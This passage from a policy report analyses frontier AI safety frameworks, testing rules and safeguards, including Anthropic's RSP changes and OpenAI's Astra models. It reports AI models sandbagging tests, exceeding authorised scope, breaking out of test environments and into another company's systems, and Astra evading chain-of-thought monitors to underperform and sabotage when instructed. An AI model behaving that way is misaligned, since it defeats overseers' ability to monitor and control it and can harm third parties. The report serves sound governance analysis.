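| Anthropic, since February 2026 | A much higher capability level, combined with certain positions of its rivals | To delay development and deployment while those conditions last |

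The thresholds leave enough room for judgement that two competent testers could place the same model on different levels. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons if it could give novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats. It reaches the Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole engineering process without a human. Microsoft has four levels, from low to critical, and distinguishes "some assistance" from "meaningful uplift".

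*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, largely because the frameworks used terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and often left it unclear who would make the final decision. The scores involve judgement and cover only what the documents contain, so a company may behave better than its framework suggests. But if a framework doesn't specify what the company would do in a given case, nobody can later prove that the company broke it.

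### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023, and many others modelled theirs on it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model only if it was far enough from the thresholds or already had the required safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

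Anthropic's main stated reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others continue with weak safeguards, it argues, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

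In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also blamed the thresholds, which it had found far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that a single company could not meet the highest security requirements. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

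Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, also report an argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. The argument is that doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could help a well-funded team develop novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security that would probably have to withstand attempted theft by states. Anthropic itself plans to apply protection at least as strong as it already uses for lesser weapons risks. When a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic is therefore no longer committed to the level of protection it thinks the danger requires.

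Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, and Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

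A model meets the very high bar for "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if the rate of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, two such years of progress would happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

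Anthropic has changed this threshold repeatedly. Under the policy in force until February 2026, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. In July the company clarified that the remaining threshold is not crossed if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It explained that the threshold should mark the start of self-reinforcing acceleration. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, but a company that can move a threshold as models approach it is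 less tightly bound than its policy at any one time suggests.

Critics disagreed with Anthropic partly about what it had originally promised. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the company had made a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was basically replacing hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

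Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They note that a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report that calls the risk too high and still defends the release would attract far less attention. They argue that if regulation is the only solution to the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they value the new public risk reports.

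Anthropic's argument explains why it might not want to pause alone, but less clearly why it had to change the policy, which already had an exception for when rivals were less careful. The rewrite reversed the default. Anthropic used to need a reason to relax its safeguards, but now its promise to delay applies only if it has good evidence about its competitors. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so that evidence will often be missing. An April 2026 update clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, as any company can.

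### Clauses about less careful rivals

The exception in Anthropic's old policy became broader over time. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was likely to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version applied when any developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, and said it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

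OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause with more conditions. OpenAI may reduce its own requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

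The passage on thresholds that METR quotes from Meta's framework contains no such exception, but the threshold may have a similar effect because it depends on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already offers the same help, Meta could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable that scenario.

One argument for such clauses is that a safeguard on one model prevents little harm if criminals can use an equally capable model elsewhere. But Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry if several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Each could truthfully report that it had added little to the existing risk while the total kept rising. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the weaker rival's slows the fall in standards but doesn't prevent it.

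Under Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the EU Code, a signatory may not proceed if the risks "stemming from the model" are unacceptable, whatever other companies do. As a signatory, Anthropic has to meet this test for models it sells in the EU, even though its voluntary policy no longer contains a general promise to pause. A company might still try to define acceptable risk by comparison with models already on sale, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether that justification is valid.

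### OpenAI's decisions on two Astra models

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold in 2026. Under its 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was at this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers, with limited access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

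The threshold did affect OpenAI's behavior. The company tightened its controls before it was sure that Astra was Critical, which is how a safety margin should work. But the release went ahead less than four weeks after the first warning. The framework allowed this, because a Critical designation requires sufficient safeguards but does not forbid release, and OpenAI was the one to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient.

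OpenAI shelved a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the clearest recent case of a leading developer giving up a planned release for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence that thresholds work, because a tendency to exceed instructions is not among the three categories that the framework tracks. The recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke out of test environments also gave the company strong reasons to be cautious, even without a framework.

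### What the laws require

None of the AI Act, SB 53 and the final RAISE Act directly bans releasing a model that is too dangerous, but two earlier American texts included such a ban.

| Law or bill | Ban on releasing a model that is too risky | Main duty on the same matter |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Yes, if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Never became law |
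| California SB 53 | No | Publish and follow a framework with thresholds |
| New York RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | Yes, if release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Replaced before it took effect |
| New York RAISE Act as amended (2026) | No | Publish and follow a framework, from January 2027 |

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not specify what they must do if mitigation fails. Measure 4.2 of the Code does, but only for signatories, which excludes companies such as Meta. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask any provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists recalls among the enforcement powers that began in August 2026. The EU is the only one of the three jurisdictions where an AI law gives a regulator explicit power to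 take a frontier model off the market.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar ban, which the 2026 amendments removed. Such a ban would have let the state challenge a company's judgement that a model was safe enough. But the word "unreasonable" gave developers little guidance before release and would have left courts to work out its meaning afterwards.

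SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the statutory text quoted by METR. The framework must describe how the company defines thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The law does not set the thresholds or dictate the outcome of the review, but a promise to stop becomes enforceable once a company includes it in the framework.

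That gives companies a reason to word the promise cautiously. A developer that wrote "we will not release" would break the law by releasing the model, while one that wrote "we may consider a pause" probably would not. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and add that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A stricter promise that Anthropic or OpenAI makes only in its voluntary policy, not in its compliance framework, may not be enforceable under SB 53.

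## Testing before release by the developer and by outsiders

A company can apply its risk thresholds only if it knows what its model can do, and it finds out mainly by testing. The early pledges dealt with testing briefly. In 2023 the companies promised the White House that insiders and outsiders would "red-team" their models, which means attacking them to bring out harmful behaviour. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before release and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Neither text sets a standard for the tests, so a company could keep its promise by running weak tests. The EU Code sets a standard in Measure 3.2 and a three-page appendix.

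### What makes a test good enough

Under Measure 3.2 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, signatories must run state-of-the-art evaluations of what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. They can choose the methods that suit the risk. The Code's examples include sets of questions, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare how far people get on a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Tests in the full assessment before a model goes on the market must meet the quality standard in Appendix 3, but the lighter checks that companies run between full assessments don't have to.

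Appendix 3.1 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the test setting. Among other things, the model must not have seen the answers in training, and the sample must be large enough. A standard approximation shows why size matters. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about:

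1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model solves half of 20 tasks, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. With 400 tasks, it falls to about 5 points. A company whose risk tier starts at 60% could not tell from the 20-task test whether its model had reached it. The Code mentions sample size as one way to demonstrate internal validity but sets no minimum.

A test has external validity if its result holds outside the test. A model may break into a simulated network that nobody is defending but fail against a real company with a security team. Signatories can address this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. A test is reproducible if other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A signatory can show this by giving the AI Office enough of that material to repeat the test.

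### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model may score poorly only because the testers used it badly. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for instance by improving the prompts, connecting it to software tools, giving it more computing time per task or training it further on similar tasks. Appendix 3.2 requires testers, at a minimum, to match the skill of the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios and to give the model the kinds of tools it is likely to have in real use.

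In the earlier scenario of a criminal group that attacks hospital software, testers would need to give the model ordinary hacking tools and let it retry after failures, because the criminals would do both. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, the testers would probably also need to retrain the model to stop refusing requests, since anyone who downloads the weights can do that.

Testers must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. The Code does not require them to rule it out, and nobody can reliably do so.

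### Safeguards, staff and time

If a company relies on a safeguard, such as a filter, to make a risk acceptable, Appendix 3.3 requires the company to test that safeguard too, including against people trying to get around it. The more the decision to release depends on the safeguard, the more thorough the test must be. The company must also consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective later.

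Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the danger in question. Indications of this include a doctorate in a relevant field, three years of relevant work, or having designed a widely used test. The teams must also have enough computing power, and engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

The Code gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of enough testing time for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, so a company could allow two weeks if it could justify the shorter period to the AI Office.

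### Outside evaluators and their access

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. According to the think tank interface, which supported the requirement, outside assessment before release was arguably the most contentious measure during drafting, and industry representatives increasingly opposed it. The final text keeps the requirement, with two exceptions.

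To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the company financially, operationally or for its management, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. The definition does not explicitly forbid the company from paying for the work, but a fee that is trivial for a large consultancy could make a small non-profit financially dependent and so disqualify it.

The Code entitles external evaluators to adequate access, information and time, on the same terms as internal teams. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. Many developers have a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without refusing. Testers need it because a refusal from the public version doesn't show whether the model is capable of the task. The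 Code does not define "adequate" or "appropriate" for a particular test, and outside evaluators have typically had limited access and little time.

Measure 3.5 gives outsiders further rights after release. The company must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its counterpart with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing them, and it may not train its models on their tests without permission. Nor may it take "legal or technical retaliation" over their testing or published findings, for instance by suing them or blocking their accounts. Evaluators keep this protection as long as they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data or using their findings as threats. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

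This protection applies to evaluators who get access after release, but Appendix 3.5, on testing before release, contains no similar clause. The protection also doesn't clearly cover commercial retaliation, such as never hiring a critical evaluator again.

### How far the two exceptions could stretch

A signatory can skip outside testing for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory must also have no reasonable grounds, including known differences between the two models, to believe that the new model materially increases the risk. The exemption also removes the duty to give outsiders access after release.

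The obvious use is for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that has already gone through the process. A new flagship should rarely qualify, because companies build flagships to outperform their predecessors. But there are several ways to stretch the exemption:

- Quick benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once both score near the maximum, so a much more capable successor could get the same score.
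- The comparison covers only "known" differences. A model may have the same abilities as its predecessor but be more inclined to exceed its instructions, and a company that tests less is less likely to notice.
- Companies may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. If each model could serve as the reference for the next, a series of minor gains could add up to a large one. The Code does not make clear whether a model that skipped outside testing can itself become a reference.
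- Models that were on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through its process. This matters less as new models outperform them.

The company must include a wide safety margin in the comparison and justify it in the Model Report, so the AI Office can challenge it. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the steps it skipped.

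The other exception applies when a company fails to find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. A company could weaken this condition by offering low pay or a tight deadline that good evaluators would refuse. Genuine shortages are also plausible. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits. A company that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how much to allow. A company that claims it could find nobody to test for cyber or biological risks would be hard to believe, since specialist organisations already do this work for its competitors. The claim would be more credible for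 manipulation, where testing methods are less developed.

### Voluntary government testing in the United States

The federal testing framework is based on Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under section 3, agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners". These partners get early access to help them secure critical infrastructure, so the government's review may end well before the public release. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence.

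President Trump had declined to sign a draft with a 90-day window in May, according to Tom's Hardware. The longest review the order provides for is 30 calendar days, or about 21 business days, which is about as long as the Code's example of enough time for most tests. The order's benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, while the Code requires tests for all four specified risks.

A White House official confirmed in August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the administration had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish it.

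Little is known about how companies have used the White House testing framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part. Altman's comment is evidence that OpenAI took part, but it doesn't show whether the review was demanding or changed anything.

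The government also intervened before the framework existed. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. De Mooy argues that this informal process had no published criteria and relied on pressure, and that the companies probably decided resisting would be worse for them than complying. If she is right, the word "voluntary" understates the government's influence over these companies.

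There is good reason for secrecy here, because a detailed account of the tests could help attackers and reveal what the government knows about offensive cyber tools. De Mooy replies that export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, with classified methods of assessment. A threshold for AI capabilities would be harder to define than a key length, but the government could at least publish a rough screening test that developers could use to see whether to expect a review.

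The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments. This would address errors in the tests but leave participation voluntary.

A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would make the reviews mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

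### Agreements with the US and UK institutes

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, also tests unreleased models by agreement with developers. These agreements let government scientists examine the models but don't give them power to stop a release.

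The American body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence over the findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Outsiders have meanwhile lost a source of published test results that did not come from the developers.

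### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training, question staff and investigate incidents, while a conventional outside tester sees a nearly finished model for a few weeks.

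More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to give evaluators full editorial control. They also asked that no payment depend on the findings and that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

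Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, an Italian news report, gives the terms. Six METR staff get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, but not to user data, legal material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. Other evaluators fall into three tiers, depending on their access and on whether they need permission to publish.

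Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. The joint group appears to conflict with the open letter's condition on other commercial business. Accenture might still meet the EU Code's definition of independence, since it is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner. But a firm can have a strong interest in keeping a partner happy without depending on it, and the letter's test deals with that problem better than the Code's.

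On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four good choices. He finds OpenAI's claim that the agreements satisfy the White House accord plausible, but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase, so access could still expand.

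A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but CNBC reports that OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. Embedding evaluators depends heavily on candid conversations with staff, but Measure 3.5 of the Code protects only the evaluators in those conversations. The companies can also withdraw the access they have granted, because no law requires the pledges.

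### What the binding laws require

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The article does not require an outside evaluator, and a recital mentions independent external testing only as an option "as appropriate". A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could therefore try to comply with internal tests alone. But the Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it itself under Article 92.

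California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in the assessment. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so, unless its framework promised an outside test. New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows the same approach.

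| Instrument | Tests by the developer | Tests by outsiders | Access or time for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(a) | Required, including adversarial tests | Not required by the article | Not specified |
| EU Code | Required, to the standard in Appendix 3 | Required before release, with two exceptions | Adequate access, including to versions with few safeguards where appropriate; 20 business days as an example |
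| Executive Order 14409 | Not covered | Voluntary government tests of cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Company must describe and follow its own approach | Company must disclose its use of third parties | Not specified |
| Anthropic's arrangement with METR | Not covered | Voluntary | Employee-like access for six people, with some data excluded |

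### How much a reader can verify

Most of what the public knows about a developer's tests comes from system cards, the documents companies publish with new models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies reported about their 2025 models with Appendix 3.2 of the Code. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes flexible limits on how much text the model could process in cyber tests, and "pass@5" results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

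Pass@5 counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 ≈ 0.67

The same model would therefore score 20% with one attempt and about 67% with five. Knowing the number of attempts lets a reader judge whether the test was generous to the model, but not whether a skilled attacker would have got more out of the model with better tools or further training, which is the question covered by Appendix 3.2.

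The AI Office receives more detail than the public. In the Model Report, the company must explain how it elicited the model's capabilities in each relevant evaluation and what access and resources the evaluators had. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The published summary needs only high-level results. Readers can run public benchmarks on the released model, but its refusals may lower the scores, and usually only the company and the evaluators it admits can test a version without refusals.

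## Safeguards on the model and security of its weights

If tests show that a model could help someone cause severe harm, the company must reduce the risk before going further. It can make the model less able or less likely to help, watch how people use it, or limit who gets access. Most of these safeguards work only while the company controls the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without filters and retrain it to stop refusing. The EU Code therefore covers safeguards in Commitment 5 and security separately in Commitment 6.

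### What makes a safeguard appropriate

Commitment 5 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues contains a single measure, Measure 5.1. It requires safeguards to be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The measure mentions jailbreaking, in which a user words requests so that the model ignores its rules, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further until it stops refusing. The company must also consider how it will release the model.

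The measure gives eight examples of safeguards, none of them compulsory. The most familiar are:

- filtering the training data, for instance to remove text that could teach the model to misreport its own reasoning
- training the model to refuse certain requests
- monitoring and filtering what users ask and what the model answers
- staging access, for instance by starting with vetted users and admitting more people as monitoring results come in

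The other examples include tools that help downstream companies reduce risk, mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour, and ways to identify AI agents. A company could leave out any of the eight if its other safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

The Code prescribes no particular safeguard, so its requirements depend heavily on the definitions in its glossary. "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer than either. Best practice is what the providers of these models accept as the best method at the time. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

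These definitions set a lower standard for safeguards than for tests. Model evaluations must be at least state of the art, while a safeguard can in principle be appropriate if it only follows best practice. A recital narrows the gap by stating that appropriate measures will "often" have to meet at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. A company can rarely do this for a frontier model, so it would struggle to defend ordinary filters on one with dangerous abilities.

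The standard also changes with industry practice. If one developer shows that a new filter stops far more jailbreaks, its competitors may have to adopt something as good. But providers decide what they accept as best practice, so the standard may rise slowly if none of them invests much in safeguards.

The AI Office can check the safeguards in the Model Report, where the company must describe each one, explain how it meets Measure 5.1 and state its limitations. The company must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full ability, so that the Office can see how much the case for release depends on the safeguards.

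### The access limits on GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, illustrates how these safeguards work together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* distinguishes two ways the model could cause severe harm: criminals might use it to attack well-protected systems, or it might take harmful actions that nobody authorised.

OpenAI tried to stop criminals from misusing the model by training it to refuse, running classifiers (programs that check for signs of misuse while the model works), and later investigating suspicious activity. Accounts it considers higher-risk get a version that refuses more. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

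That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

Real jailbreak attempts are not independent, and the classifiers would catch some of them, but a model that refuses nine out of ten still needs other safeguards.

One safeguard on GPT-6 Astra was staged access. OpenAI first offered the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted advanced cybersecurity work much more tightly. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for it, and the company planned to include more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

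So OpenAI staged access to a dangerous ability more strictly than access to the model itself. This fits a position Sam Altman took in August. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is not "a good strategy to keep powerful models to a chosen few". A wide release with a narrow restriction gives most customers most of the benefit. It also depends more on the refusals and classifiers, because they must separate forbidden from permitted work for millions of users.

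The restrictions hinder legitimate users. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges they will prevent some work by agencies and businesses to fix their own security flaws. The safeguards can also interrupt harmless tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to cybersecurity. When an action is flagged, ChatGPT may ask the user to review it, but for developers who connect their own software to Astra, the task stops.

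A recital of the Code encourages safeguards that target a risk while preserving beneficial abilities, and gives biomedical research as an example. OpenAI's restriction does this only roughly, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack, so vetting users is more useful than filtering requests. The case for the restriction is strongest while no comparable model is widely available. Once attackers can get similar help elsewhere, the restriction mostly holds back defenders.

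Astra's release closely matches the Code's example of staged access, in which a company admits more users as monitoring results come in. However, *Path to Astra* gives no threshold for test results or misuse rates that must be met before more people get the advanced abilities. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI widens access because the evidence is good or because customers want it.

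OpenAI relies mainly on training to prevent unauthorised actions by the model itself, and adds monitors that can stop a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got away with sabotage. These findings come largely from tests that pushed the model to misbehave, so they do not show that Astra does this in ordinary use, but they do mean that a safety margin for this model should allow for misbehaviour that the monitors miss.

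### Safeguards during training and internal use

A model can cause harm before any customer uses it. Companies test unfinished models with tools and code, and their own staff use new models for months before the public does. Commitment 5 of the Code covers the whole life of a model, and the glossary's definition of "use" includes use by the company itself. But the company can rely on the Code's lighter tests until the full assessment before release.

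In 2026, OpenAI added its own rules for this period. In July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused staff access to a model for long-running tasks after failures that its existing tests had not caught. OpenAI restored limited access once it had built new tests and monitoring. In August, it paused some training for two weeks after its agents had broken into another company's systems.

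That pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for good results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's conditions for restarting work. Staff must pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. By September, a model also had to pass an alignment test before staff could use it.

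On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more general rule that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

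The documentation would cover how training discourages harmful behaviour, how the company contains the model and how it monitors it. A Chinese news report, 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out how decisions would work:

1. The team that wants to run the training writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent that looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
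3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, and each of them can veto the run.
4. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a new problem could invalidate the case, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The written dissent is a useful addition because the people who want to train a model are badly placed to find the flaws in their own argument. The veto is formally strong, but everyone who holds it works for the company and has reason to care about its competitive position. The proposal gives no outsider the power to stop a training run.

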